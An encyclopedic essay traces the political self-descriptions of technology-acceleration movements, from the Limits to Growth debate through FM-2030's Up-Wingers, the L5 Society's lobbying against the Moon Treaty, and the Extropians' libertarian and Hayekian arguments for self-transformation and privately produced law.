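# The political identities of technology-acceleration movements from the 1970s to today

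## Background: growth, precaution and the groups that argued for faster technology

Technology-acceleration movements are groups that make faster technological progress a political aim in itself, whereas a company may want one product approved and a government may fund research for defence. The earliest of them appeared in the United States in the early 1970s. Since then their members have described themselves as neither left nor right, or as anarchists, social democrats, libertarians and, in some recent cases, servants of a natural process that no human directs. Many of today's groups care most about artificial intelligence (AI), while the first ones cared more about outer space, energy and death.

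### The dispute over limits

The movements began as one side of an argument about economic growth. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) argued the other side in a famous book, *The Limits to Growth*, which reported the results of running a computer model of the world forward to 2100. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, industrialists, officials and others.

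The model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Two feedback loops made population and industry grow exponentially, since more people have more children and more factories produce the means to build more factories. Famine, pollution and depletion counter this growth, but they act late, so population and industry exceed the level that the planet can sustain, and the overshoot lowers that level further. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if the trends of the time continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity.

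Stopping one loop alone did not help. When the team held population constant from 1975 but let industry grow, industry still exhausted the resources. One stable run held both constant (industry from 1990) and added six more policies, such as cutting resource use per unit of output to a quarter of its 1970 level. Average income in that run was about $1,800 a year, half the American average at the time and three times the world average. In a less drastic version of the plan, delaying the policies from 1975 to 2000 used up about as many resources in those 25 years as acting in 1975 used in 125.

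These are facts about a model, which its makers themselves called "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished". Whether they are also facts about the world depends a good deal on technology, because invention might keep raising the ceiling. Meadows and colleagues had considered this, and their reply matters more for what came later than the forecast does. They described technological optimism as "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to their findings. Technology, they argued, can relieve the symptoms of growth in a finite system while the growth itself goes on. They did not want to do without it: recycling, pollution control and contraceptives would be vital, provided that society also put deliberate checks on growth. But they hoped that society would answer three questions before it adopted any new technology widely:

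1. What physical and social side-effects will large-scale use have?
2. What social changes does proper use require, and how long will they take?
3. If the technology removes a natural limit to growth, which limit comes next, and will people prefer its pressures to the old ones?

That is a heavy demand, because nobody can say with much confidence which limit a growing economy will meet after the present one. A strict reader could therefore use the team's list of questions to delay almost anything. The team addressed the questions to "society" and did not say who would judge the answers.

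American law was already moving in a similar direction. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in late 1969, and President Nixon signed it on New Year's Day 1970. The act required federal agencies to submit an environmental impact statement, a report on the likely consequences, for any planned project that bore on the environment. Millions of people joined the first Earth Day that April. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in December to set and enforce pollution standards, according to *The Guardian* (1992), an official EPA history. The agency's timeline of the decade also lists the Clean Air Act and, in 1972, new laws on pesticides and water pollution.

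*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, enacted that October, created an Office of Technology Assessment to give the US Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of new applications of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board with a non-voting director. The Office could gather evidence and report on alternatives, but it had no power to stop anything. Congress ended its funding in 1995.

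These instruments varied greatly in strength. The EPA could enforce standards, the impact statement required an agency to study a project's effects before building it, and the Office of Technology Assessment could only inform Congress. Neither the impact statement nor the Office went as far as the precautionary principle, the later rule that serious possible harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. They shared the premise that a public body should examine a technology's effects early, while there was still a choice to make.

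### The people who answered

The acceleration movements formed in opposition to this politics. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who proposed building cities in orbit, is the clearest early case. Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of Patrick McCray's history of O'Neill and similar scientists, describes them as people who took the Club of Rome's predictions as a challenge. O'Neill thought the Club's remedy would need something close to totalitarian regulation, and that settling space would avoid it. In a 1974 article, he estimated that the human population could eventually reach at least 20,000 times its size at the time if people used the material in the asteroids. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, calls this "a breakout from the limits to growth". O'Neill's admirers formed the L5 Society in 1975 to promote the plan, according to daviddarling.info's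 *L5 Society*.

O'Neill first set his students the problem of space colonies in the autumn of 1969, because he worried that they were growing cynical about science. FM-2030, the futurist whose "Up-Wingers" rejected both left and right, published *Optimism One* in 1970. Both men had started before the MIT team published anything, so at first they were responding to an existing mood rather than to the team's book. Michaud connects that mood with the Vietnam war, the environmental movement and a suspicion of large technical projects, especially nuclear power. The book later supported that mood with numbers, and the oil crisis of 1973–74 made the numbers look plausible.

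In a debate on space colonies that the National Space Society hosts, a co-author of the MIT book objected that the space settlers could reach any of their goals for less money on Earth, and that a new frontier seemed to "block constructive response to problems here on Earth". The disagreement was still going on in 2000, when Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropian movement in 1988, put two books by Julian Simon on a reading list on economics and society. Simon was an economist who denied that the world was running out of resources. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, took their inclusion as a sign that most Extropians still firmly opposed environmentalism.

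Enthusiasm for radical technology has come from socialists as well as from friends of the free market like Simon and More. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) begins its history of the wish to remake humanity with two British socialists of the years after the First World War, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Both thought that transforming the species required abolishing capitalism, looked forward to a technocratic world government, and favoured eugenics alongside genetic engineering. Haldane predicted that embryos would grow outside the womb, and Bernal imagined people replacing their organs with machinery, joining their brains electrically and living in hollowed-out asteroids. After 1945 the leading advocates were increasingly liberal and American, and computing and AI joined biology as the expected means of transformation. Julian Huxley, the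 biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was an anti-communist who rejected socialist planning. The history uses "liberal" broadly, to cover everyone from social democrats to libertarians who puts individual liberty first and accepts a capitalist economy. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) distinguishes three liberal ideas of what makes the future: the individual who transforms himself, the market that orders scattered knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Because Bell and Taillandier follow pairs of well-known thinkers in Britain and the United States, their history shows how the politics of prominent advocates changed, but not necessarily the politics of advocates in general.

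### Terms

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits, such as ageing or limited intellect. It overlaps with the wish for acceleration, but a transhumanist can want human enhancement to come slowly and under strict regulation, and someone who wants faster technology may care only about power stations.

The Singularity is the expected break in history after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in a 1993 essay. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. The two ideas developed in the same circles. In 1998, members of the new World Transhumanist Association began drafting a Transhumanist Declaration, whose text Hughes reprints. One clause says that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary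 prohibitions" prevented the benefits of technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies made intelligent life extinct. People who could sign that clause together in 1999 later disagreed about which of these two dangers deserved more weight.

Accelerationism is a family of theories holding that people should intensify capitalism or technology instead of resisting it. Its left and right wings disagree about the purpose of doing so. The word also names a white-supremacist strategy of committing violent attacks in the hope of hastening the collapse of society. That strategy is unrelated to the movements described here.

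### What a group calls itself, and what else to look at

A group's political identity is how it names itself, its opponents and its allies. In 2001 the Extropians announced a Progress Action Coalition to fight "neo-Luddites", a label they applied to opponents ranging from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, to Greenpeace. Joy and Greenpeace had little in common except that each wanted to stop some technology that the Extropians supported.

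A movement's description of itself does not always match its members' politics. More wrote in 2000 that Extropianism was not "libertarian" and could suit several kinds of open society. In a poll of the Extropian email list in early 2002, reported by Hughes, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% chose other positions, mostly in favour of a minimal state. Hughes concluded that the membership had stayed libertarian while its founder moderated. He had a stake in the matter, because he wanted a democratic, more egalitarian transhumanism to replace the Extropian kind. The people who answer a poll on an email list are also not a random sample of a movement. Even so, the poll does not strictly contradict More, because he was describing the politics the doctrine permitted, not the politics its members had chosen.

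A movement's funders may lobby for different goals from those of its members. A donor can pay for the movement's conferences, or for a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), to get one particular law passed. Members may not want that law, or may never have heard of it. Lobbying can also lead a group to move away from its creed. Hughes expected that if the Extropians really campaigned against bans on cloning or stem-cell research, they would have to face the ways the state supports science, and would become less anarchist.

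The table lists the main groups in order. Some founding dates are uncertain. Bell and Taillandier date the World Transhumanist Association to 1998 and the Extropy Institute to 1988, while Hughes gives 1997 and 1992.

| Date | Group | Political identity or aim, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Up-Wingers (manifesto; organised group 1976–87) | Beyond left and right |
| 1975 | L5 Society (merged into the National Space Society, 1987) | Space settlement, with supporters from several camps |
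| 1988 | Extropians | Libertarian, often anarchist |
| 1995 | Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit | Capitalism as a process beyond human control |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+) | Politically mixed, broadly liberal democratic |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | At first for hastening superintelligence, then for making it safe |
| 2004 | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | Technoprogressive: radical technology, public regulation, access for all |
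| 2013 | Left accelerationists | Automation as a way beyond capitalism |
| 2019 | Progress studies | Research into the causes of progress, and reform to speed it up |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | The fastest possible development of AI |
| 2023 | Defensive acceleration (d/acc) | Faster work on technologies that protect people and spread power |
| 2025 | Abundance movement | Liberals who want government to make building easier |
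| 2025–26 | Super PACs with AI-industry money | Election spending against strict AI laws |

Labels like these don't show many of the differences between groups, since two groups can both call for faster technology and want nearly opposite things from a government. The groups differ in which danger they feared most, who they thought should be allowed to stop a technology, what they wanted from the state, and what they expected of AI.

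The MIT team's position is a useful baseline because so many later ones respond to it. Meadows and colleagues feared overshoot and collapse, and thought that society might hold a technology back until it had answers about the consequences. They wanted deliberate limits on population and industrial capital, which in practice would require governments, though they admitted that their model could not show how to bring those limits about. They used a computer to run the model, but AI played no part in their argument.

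## The 1970s: Up-Wingers and space settlers

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, gave the Up-Wingers their name and nearly all their ideas. The son of an Iranian diplomat, he served on the United Nations (UN) Conciliation Commission for Palestine from 1952 to 1954 and then became a novelist in New York. His novel *Identity Card* (1966) is about a man who goes back to Iran from the West, loses the card that would let him leave, and ends up dead in a gutter, according to *The Future Takes Forever*, Bidoun's biographical essay based on Esfandiary's papers. In 1970 he was arguing that nations were obsolete. Vice dates his new name to that year, but the notebooks that Bidoun cites show him settling on it only in about 1985. He would have turned 100 in 2030, and he expected people to be ageless by then, but he died of cancer in 2000.

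### Why left and right both looked conservative

FM-2030's *Optimism One* (1970) began with an argument about history. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, he wrote that an ordinary worker in a modern community had more comfort, more rights and better protection from death than the richest aristocrat of ancient Greece. He was responding to Western intellectuals who thought technology dehumanising. According to Bell and Taillandier, he accused them of wanting "the East to remain cross-legged and contemplative" while they improved their own lives. He had written for years about poor societies, and could fairly point out that a general retreat from technology would harm the poor.

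*Up-Wingers* (1973) turned this optimism into a political position. Conservatives, liberals and socialists disagree about how people should live, but they all assume that people will die and that humanity will live on one planet. The "Right-Left establishment", FM-2030 wrote, "simply strives to make life better within this predicament". He concluded that even the far left was conservative about the things that mattered most, whereas an Up-Winger accepts no human predicament as permanent.

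In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), FM-2030 applied the same reasoning to institutions. He argued that left and right both want better schools, hospitals and postal services, whereas Up-Wingers want their successors, such as electronic mail and medicine at a distance. He ranked death as the first problem because he thought every other human constraint derived from it. The book is a set of quizzes in which readers score their own progress. In the ideology quiz, direct democracy earns two points, while representative government and dictatorship earn none. Capitalism, socialism and a mixture of the two also earn none.

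FM-2030's argument proves less than he wanted, because two parties may share an assumption and still have real disagreements about everything else. If a treatment for ageing became available, for example, they would argue about who should pay for it.

### Cybernation

FM-2030 responded to that worry by predicting that there would soon be nothing to quarrel over. He called the mechanism "cybernation", by which he meant automating economic, political and scientific activity through decentralised computer networks. It works in three steps.

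1. **Automation ends work.** Robots run the factories, and solar and nuclear power supply cheap energy. Goods become so plentiful that, as he put it, "We no longer need to redistribute anything." Capitalism and socialism both organise labour and divide scarce goods, so both lose their purpose.
2. **Networks replace representatives.** Teaching, medicine and other services reach people directly, without a bureaucracy. In "Up-Wing Priorities", a 1981 magazine article that Vice quotes, people vote on issues by transceiver every week or month, and computers work out the probable consequences of each referendum and broadcast them to the voters.
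3. **Government runs out of things to do.** Once machines handle production and citizens decide everything else themselves, leaders have no function. He expected government to exist "mainly in name" by the first decade of the new century.

The last step doesn't follow from the other two. A referendum binds the people who lost it, so somebody has to enforce the result. Whoever words the question and programs the computers that forecast the consequences also has a good deal of power. Direct democracy also conflicts with FM-2030's own complaint in *Up-Wingers* that politicians were too exposed to "the whims of the conservative masses" to pursue distant goals. It would put those same masses in charge, and they could vote to ban any technology they disliked.

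He seems not to have worried about who should be allowed to stop a technology, because he thought nobody could stop progress anyway. By 1989 he was writing that no government, movement or corporate interest could "any longer slow down" its acceleration.

He was just as relaxed about AI. He objected to the word "artificial" because he considered everything that happens in the world part of nature, and he preferred the term "ultraintelligent machines". He expected people to carry microcomputers in their brains and bodies, which would store information and connect their minds. He also hoped that future supercomputers would predict changes in the climate and help prevent them.

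His dates were badly wrong. The extract in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)* predicts that death will be "rare and accidental" by about 2010 and that the family will disappear. Some of his other forecasts, including electronic mail and telemedicine, came true. But those technologies arrived without the politics he expected them to bring, which is a problem for his theory that technology would cause political change.

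### Why libertarians liked the first book and not the second

F. M. Esfandiary's wish to do away with "the very institution of government" sounded libertarian, and it attracted libertarians' attention. In 1974, William Danks, a doctoral student in political science, reviewed *Optimism One* and *Up-Wingers* for the libertarian magazine Reason. He called the first "a joy to read", but the second dismayed him: "The statist premises have finally taken their toll."

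FM-2030's writing offers plenty of support for Danks's view. He wanted "our house" and "our land" to replace "my house" and "my land". He told readers that the UN was their world government, and he called for a UN Technological Council to plan transport, communications and computing. He also wanted communities to ban competitive sport. Bell and Taillandier add that he thought technology would make privacy and individual rights, as well as property, obsolete.

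His most radical plan concerned births. A UN-sponsored World Child Center, staffed by geneticists, demographers and environmentalists, would collect and select cells to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn life". He called individual rights in procreation "primitive" and thought that young people should perhaps have to deposit their sperm or eggs at a national centre. Bell and Taillandier describe this as a global eugenic programme, though he did not use the term. In the profile *Man of the Future*, Mar complains that FM-2030 never worked out how to organise the scheme or decide which cells were healthiest. The plan also fits badly with his promise of limitless abundance. In a passage that Mar quotes, he says that people must decide together "how many new lives the world can accommodate", which is close to what the MIT team was asking.

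Danks's explanation was that FM-2030 wanted a libertarian society but knew only socialist ways of getting there. In Danks's view, FM-2030 had not understood that somebody must produce goods before anyone can share them, and "socialism plus the computer still equals socialism". Part of this criticism holds even for readers who don't share Danks's faith in markets, because someone must still decide what automated factories make. Where FM-2030 said who would decide, he chose planners.

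But it is doubtful that he was ever a libertarian. Even *Optimism One* treated the UN as a hopeful institution, which Danks noticed but considered a side issue. FM-2030 wanted to free people from everything exclusive, including family, nation, possessions, and even a fixed body and sex. Libertarians defend what belongs to the individual against the collective, whereas FM-2030 thought the feeling of owning things was itself a restraint. He could therefore attack government and private property in the same book without seeing a contradiction.

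### A movement that did not seek power

The UpWingers formed around these books and lasted from 1976 to 1987. Bell and Taillandier describe a small group based in New York, while Bidoun describes a club of science-fiction enthusiasts and Los Angeles suburbanites who took holidays together and held festivals in a state park. The group's manifesto, reprinted in Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006), states that members "do not run for office" and "do not seek power". They meant to inspire people and launch projects. FM-2030 also used the name for a consulting company, Up-Wingers Inc., which gave seminars to chief executives.

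The ideas spread mainly through readers. Timothy Leary, the psychologist famous for promoting psychedelic drugs, quoted *Up-Wingers* in 1977 to support his view that psychedelic experiments anticipated an immortal, "interspecies" future. Leary connected FM-2030's futurism with the counterculture, which was part of the later Californian transhumanists' background. Max More later counted FM-2030 among his predecessors.

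Thomas makes the main philosophical objection to these ideas in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025). He argues that technology can supply means but cannot settle which ends are worth having. In his view, calling a future "enhanced" is a value judgement, and a movement that claims to have left politics behind hides both that judgement and the question of who controls the machines. Thomas writes as an opponent, from an environmentalist position that he places at the "down" end of the axis, and much of his article concerns the technology billionaires of the 2020s, whom FM-2030 could not have had in mind.

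FM-2030 has a decent reply, since he never claimed to do without values or even ideology. His 1989 book defends ideologies as useful in confusing times and gives readers two points for agreeing. He was open about his goals, the first of which was abolishing death, and about his plans for births and property. He did reject the idea that left and right were the only choices.

This answers the charge of concealment, but it makes Up-Wing one more ideology. Its supporters must defend its ends against those of other ideologies, and they have the old disputes among themselves. Danks fully shared the optimism of *Optimism One*, but as soon as he opened the sequel he was arguing about property and planning, as libertarians and socialists had for generations.

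### O'Neill's colonies and the law of the Moon

FM-2030 considered settling space urgent because it "frees us of all finiteness". Gerard O'Neill also wanted to escape the limits to growth by settling space, but unlike FM-2030, he had an engineering plan. His admirers in the L5 Society had a lobbyist. The society was named after a point in the Moon's orbit, equally far from the Moon and the Earth, where gravity would hold a colony in place. Many people joined in 1977, when O'Neill published *The High Frontier*. According to daviddarling.info, planners of the colonies assumed that the Space Shuttle would make launches much cheaper and would fly sixty times a year. Both assumptions proved too optimistic.

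The settlers therefore depended on the state for transport. They also needed to use material from the Moon or the asteroids, and in 1979 this brought them into conflict with the UN. A new Moon Treaty declared the resources of space the "common heritage of mankind" and provided for an international regime to govern their use once exploitation was "about to become feasible". L5 objected that this would stifle the development the colonies relied on. According to an encyclopedia article on the L5 Society, the group also objected to limits on private property and to a ban on altering the environment of other worlds, which would have ruled out making them habitable.

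The US State Department supported the treaty. Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that the treaty's defenders replied that the text set no firm rules for developing the Moon and left them for later. That was true, but it would have done little to reassure anyone who had to raise money for a lunar mine without knowing who would control its output.

According to Michaud, L5 became the first citizens' pro-space group to employ a professional lobbyist when it hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer. On 6 September 1979, a few weeks before the UN was due to open the Moon Treaty for signature, Ratiner warned a House subcommittee about the consequences of signing it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). He also trained L5 members to lobby. One of the most active was Eric Drexler, later known for his work on nanotechnology.

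### How much did the lobbying matter?

The United States never signed the treaty and the Senate never voted on it, although admirers of L5 often say that the group defeated it in the Senate in 1980. The treaty failed in the United States because of delay, so the question is why President Carter did not sign it while he could.

There is good evidence that L5 helped. In May 1980, Multinational Monitor called the "little known" group the leading opposition to the treaty. That January, Representative James Santini, chair of a House committee on mining, had written to Ratiner to "applaud" his efforts, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980). No member of Congress had come out in support of the treaty by then. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had asked the State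 Department to reconsider, and that Carter had ordered a second review. According to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), the department's legal adviser conceded at Senate hearings in July that there was no chance of a signature before the following year.

However, the treaty also had powerful opponents outside L5. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* described newspaper advertisements in which United Technologies, a large aerospace conglomerate, accused the treaty of "socializing the moon". Ratiner had earlier represented Kennecott Copper, a mining company. After Ronald Reagan won the November 1980 election, a White House official told L5 News (1982) that the new administration had given "serious notice" of its opposition, and insiders considered the treaty "essentially dead", although neither the administration nor the Senate had taken an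 official position.

Several of these reports come from L5's own newsletter, and the society had every reason to play up its role. The political scientists Michaud cites for the view that pro-space groups became a political force in 1979 and 1980 were also space activists. Still, L5 was testifying in September 1979, early enough to help organise the opposition, and that opposition probably helped delay the decision until after the election. After that, Reagan's hostility would very likely have been enough by itself to stop the treaty. Nobody can say whether a re-elected Carter would have signed, or whether the aerospace companies would have stopped the treaty without L5.

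The campaign also put the space settlers at odds with FM-2030, who wanted international bodies to plan technology for everyone. The settlers asked the American government to keep an international body out. L5 had no party line beyond this. A congressman joked in 1984 that its members were five per cent Democrat, five per cent Republican and "ninety percent anarchist", but they had hired a lobbyist and their plans required a government shuttle. AI played no part in their campaign. They feared scarcity and the controls that might come with it, and they wanted the state to provide cheap launches and leave the resources of space open to those who could reach them. They got their way on the treaty, which only required a president not to sign it, but they did not get cheap launches, which would have taken years of public spending.

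## The Extropians: technology without the state

Max More admired FM-2030 but read him selectively. The reading list in More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996), the creed of the movement that More co-founded, includes *Optimism One* and *Are You a Transhuman?* but leaves out *Up-Wingers*, the book whose plans for world government had dismayed Danks. It also includes Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and *The Machinery of Freedom*, in which the economist David Friedman argues that a society can do without a state. The Extropians wanted much of what FM-2030 had wanted from technology, including an end to ageing and a life beyond the Earth, but they expected free people trading with one another to bring it about. They most feared that other people, usually acting through a government, would stop them.

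More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. He was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, according to McClellan's 1995 Observer cover story, *The Tomorrow People*. He studied at Oxford, moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and started the magazine *Extropy* there with another student, Tom W. Bell. Bell coined the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The first issue, in 1988, had a print run of fifty copies, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994.

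Hughes's date of 1992 for the founding of the Extropy Institute looks more accurate than 1990, the date the institute later gave. The list of contents in Reboil's *Extropy* shows that the magazine announced the institute's launch in its ninth issue, and the eighth came out in the winter of 1991–92. The institute was always small. In 1995 it had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people followed the email list, and More admitted to McClellan that it was just scraping by. The magazine had several thousand subscribers, by Goertzel's account.

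### Why planners could not direct self-transformation

*Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) is the fullest statement of the Extropians' political case. It builds on spontaneous order, the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for social order that arises from voluntary actions without a central planner. More's examples include languages and markets, and he extended the idea to living species. He thought spontaneous orders were better than designed ones for whole societies, because nobody can understand enough of a society to design it. He did not think they were always better, since anyone writing a paper has to plan it.

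The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among billions of people, and they cannot put much of it into words. A good shopkeeper may be unable to explain to an official what she does right. Even if she could, the facts would change before the official had combined her report with everyone else's. Prices avoid this problem because a manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise will use less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

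More then applied the argument to changing human beings. He argued that nobody knows in advance which changes to the body or mind will work, or for whom, and that many people trying different things will learn more than a panel of experts would. People should therefore be free to experiment on themselves, as long as they don't interfere with others doing the same. He wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and blamed it for many thousands of early deaths a year. He also wanted constitutional protection for self-modification. Parents would choose their children's genes without government involvement, the opposite of FM-2030's World Child Center. On this view, only the person using a technology and anyone whose rights it violates are entitled to stop it.

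The step from economic planning to drug regulation is weaker than the rest. Hayek's argument works best against an authority that tries to direct everything at once, but an agency that bans one poisonous drug only needs to know about that drug. Max More could answer that the agency must still weigh risks and benefits for patients whose circumstances and wishes it doesn't know. That is a good argument for letting adults take risks with their own bodies, but a much weaker one for allowing experiments that can hurt other people, such as work on a dangerous virus.

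More proposed to remedy harm to others by extending private property. He told McClellan that the oceans and the air should have owners, because at present "anybody can pollute them without having to pay for it". But somebody has to define those property rights, trace the damage and collect the money, which is difficult when smoke from thousands of chimneys drifts over millions of people. Compensation is also no use after a disaster that leaves nobody to claim it. In his 1996 principles, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but did not explain what would happen to a careless developer.

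### Law as something to buy

Max More left open whether protecting property requires a state, and referred readers to *Privately Produced Law*, an article by his co-founder in the same issue (Bell, 1991). Bell argued that a government could contract out its army, police and mint and still be a state as long as it controlled the law. He therefore asked whether "Statists or consumers" should make law.

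Bell's answer relies on insurance. Suppose that a builder and a customer fall out, and their contract names no arbitrator.

1. They can agree on a private court. Courts compete for business, so a biased one soon loses its customers.
2. If the builder refuses to appear, the customer claims on her legal insurance. Her insurer pays her and takes over the right to sue.
3. Her insurer arranges a hearing with the builder's insurer. If he loses, his premiums go up or he loses his policy, and a credit bureau warns other insurers about him.
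4. If he has no insurance, her insurer pursues him or sells the claim to a bounty hunter. Whoever catches him can take part of his wages or, at worst, put him in a workhouse until he has paid.

Bell expected most courts to settle on similar rules protecting people and their property, because both parties must accept the court and because common standards save money. He pointed to Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve men guaranteed one another's good behaviour, paid one another's fines and expelled persistent offenders. He also pointed to commercial arbitration, which was taking business from American state courts. The largest arbitration association received 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980.

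Bell reports an objection from the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner that private arbitration works because state courts back it. He thought others had answered them, but his own history raises a harder problem. As he tells it, English kings first gained power over the law by charging a fee to make strong defendants face weak plaintiffs in court. Helped by foreign threats and the prestige of the Church, this business grew until royal law had absorbed nearly all other law. A successful protection company might gain power in the same way. Bell replied that aggression is expensive for a firm that cannot tax, and that rival firms would resist it. But the kings' legal business had also started with fees. He admitted that "no one can guarantee that privately produced law would work", and said in a note that he did not consider himself an anarcho-capitalist.

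Hal Finney, who had written for *Extropy* about electronic cash, pointed out a different difficulty in a message to the list, *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses* (Finney, 1997). A market in law need not produce libertarian law, because living under a rule that most people despise may become prohibitively expensive. Extropians had particular reason to worry, because many of their neighbours might pay a good deal for courts that prohibited cloning. Bell had quoted Friedman's view that people will pay more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. That is plausible for petty interference, but opponents of cloning consider it a serious matter.

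The *Cyphernomicon*, a long document about cryptography and politics, reports that the Extropians experimented with competing legal codes among themselves and that it did not go very well. This does not seem to have shaken their confidence much. Greg Burch, a Houston lawyer and later the institute's vice president, still reported that many Extropians thought private codes could "more or less completely" replace the coercive state (Burch 1996, *Re: Moving Beyond Government "Solutions"*).

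### A country of their own

In an article of 1991–92, Bell proposed a separate community called Extropia. Its main feature, according to the abstract he later posted under the pen name T.0. Morrow, was that everyone who joined would explicitly agree to do so (Morrow 1998, *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article*). Existing states, by contrast, claim the obedience of people who never agreed to obey. Members would reach Extropia by founding a series of organisations, each giving them more freedom to live as Extropians than the last. Children born there, unlike the founders, would not have consented to join.

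The open sea appealed to Extropians because no state owns it. In 1994 *Extropy* published Bell's "The Last Free Place on Earth" alongside a practical article on colonising the ocean. When a list member asked about living on a large ship in international waters, More recommended both (More 1996, *Re: Aurora, Land of the Libertarians!!*). McClellan described the idea to British readers as a floating free state made out of old oil tankers.

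Nobody built it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, observed in *Re: New Utopia* (1998) that several similar projects had failed, most while still on paper, because many people liked the idea but few wanted to pay for it. Bell kept working on the idea and later became the legal adviser to the seasteaders, a movement for floating communities. The search for a place outside the state led them to ask a government for permission. Reason's *Seasteading in Paradise* describes Bell visiting Polynesia with a group that put its case to the president and several ministers.

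### Artificial minds and the people left behind

In his 1991 essay, More treated AI as another spontaneous order. He thought AI built from explicit rules had made little progress because it followed a formal model of processing, which reminded him of neoclassical economics. The brain, in his view, was instead a spontaneous order with no central processor. Neural networks, which organise themselves in response to feedback, seemed more promising to him. He also liked a proposal by Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller to run computers as markets, in which programs would bid against each other for memory and disk space. A mind might consist of many such agents, coordinated by prices. By 1996 he was predicting that people would end up "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis".

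This gave the Extropians a reason to welcome AI without planning for it. Yet More also stressed that a spontaneous order has no purpose of its own. If a powerful mind develops in the same way, nobody has chosen its goals.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who gave the keynote speech at the first Extropian conference, did not expect humans to keep up. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked him what robots would mean for society and the economy. Moravec replied that it hardly mattered what people did, because "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The exchange disturbed Goertzel, who reprints it, but he says Moravec was playing devil's advocate and contrasts the remark with More's hope that a superior being would "exude benevolence". So it would be unfair to treat the remark as Extropian policy.

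But it does expose a gap in the policy. The rule against interfering with others would protect the people left behind from attack but give them no claim to a share of what the robots produced. More told McClellan that the benefits would eventually reach everyone. Goertzel considered that argument plausible but wrong, and was struck by how little attention the Extropians gave it.

They paid little attention to catastrophe either. Hughes found that people on the list occasionally discussed it but generally dismissed the risks as easy to fix or worth taking. In a poll of list participants in early 2002, the average date given for the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future was 2017.

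### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

More first published his Extropian Principles in 1990 and kept revising them. By the early 1990s there were five, whose initials spell "BEST DO IT SO": Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. In January 1996, More wrote under Spontaneous Order that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of distributed power that the market would coordinate.

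That August, More announced in a message to the list, *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), that "Self-Ownership" would replace Spontaneous Order. He had been thinking of removing the old principle for more than a year. He wrote that most people did not understand it and that it might suggest that Extropians liked "all spontaneous orders and their products". With the second reason, More conceded that Extropians did not like every spontaneous order. Religions, for example, also spread without a central planner, and Extropians mostly disliked religion.

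Replacing Spontaneous Order with Self-Ownership would not have changed the Extropians' politics much. Max More explained in September 1996 that Self-Ownership would include both free markets and spontaneous order, and in his 1991 essay he had already made self-ownership the basis of all property rights. The replacement seems never to have reached a published version, since Spontaneous Order was still in the draft of version 3.0 two years later.

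The larger change came in October 1998, when More wrote that he was dropping Spontaneous Order and "any talk of markets as fundamental", and drafting a principle called "Open Society" instead. A list member, J. Maxwell Legg, had proposed an economy that would allocate goods without money. More replied in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) that such a system would be "perfectly compatible" with Extropian principles if anyone could make it work. He still thought markets of some kind were usually best, but "I no longer want to make that an essential part of the principles". He continued to reject central authorities that forbid experiments, writing that "A Stalinist transhumanism is *not* compatible" with the principles.

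The finished text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), lists seven principles, the fifth of which favours "the rule of law and decentralization of power". More now described law and government as means to happiness and progress. He refused to commit Extropians to "any particular laws or economic structures" as ultimate ends, and he no longer listed democracy among the things humanity was leaving behind. But he kept, almost unchanged, a sentence from 1996 denying that experts could ever understand or steer anything as complex as a whole society.

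So More kept Hayek's argument about knowledge but dropped the claim that it pointed to one economic system for all time. This was arguably more consistent, because if nobody knows enough to design a society, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the free market will always be the best system.

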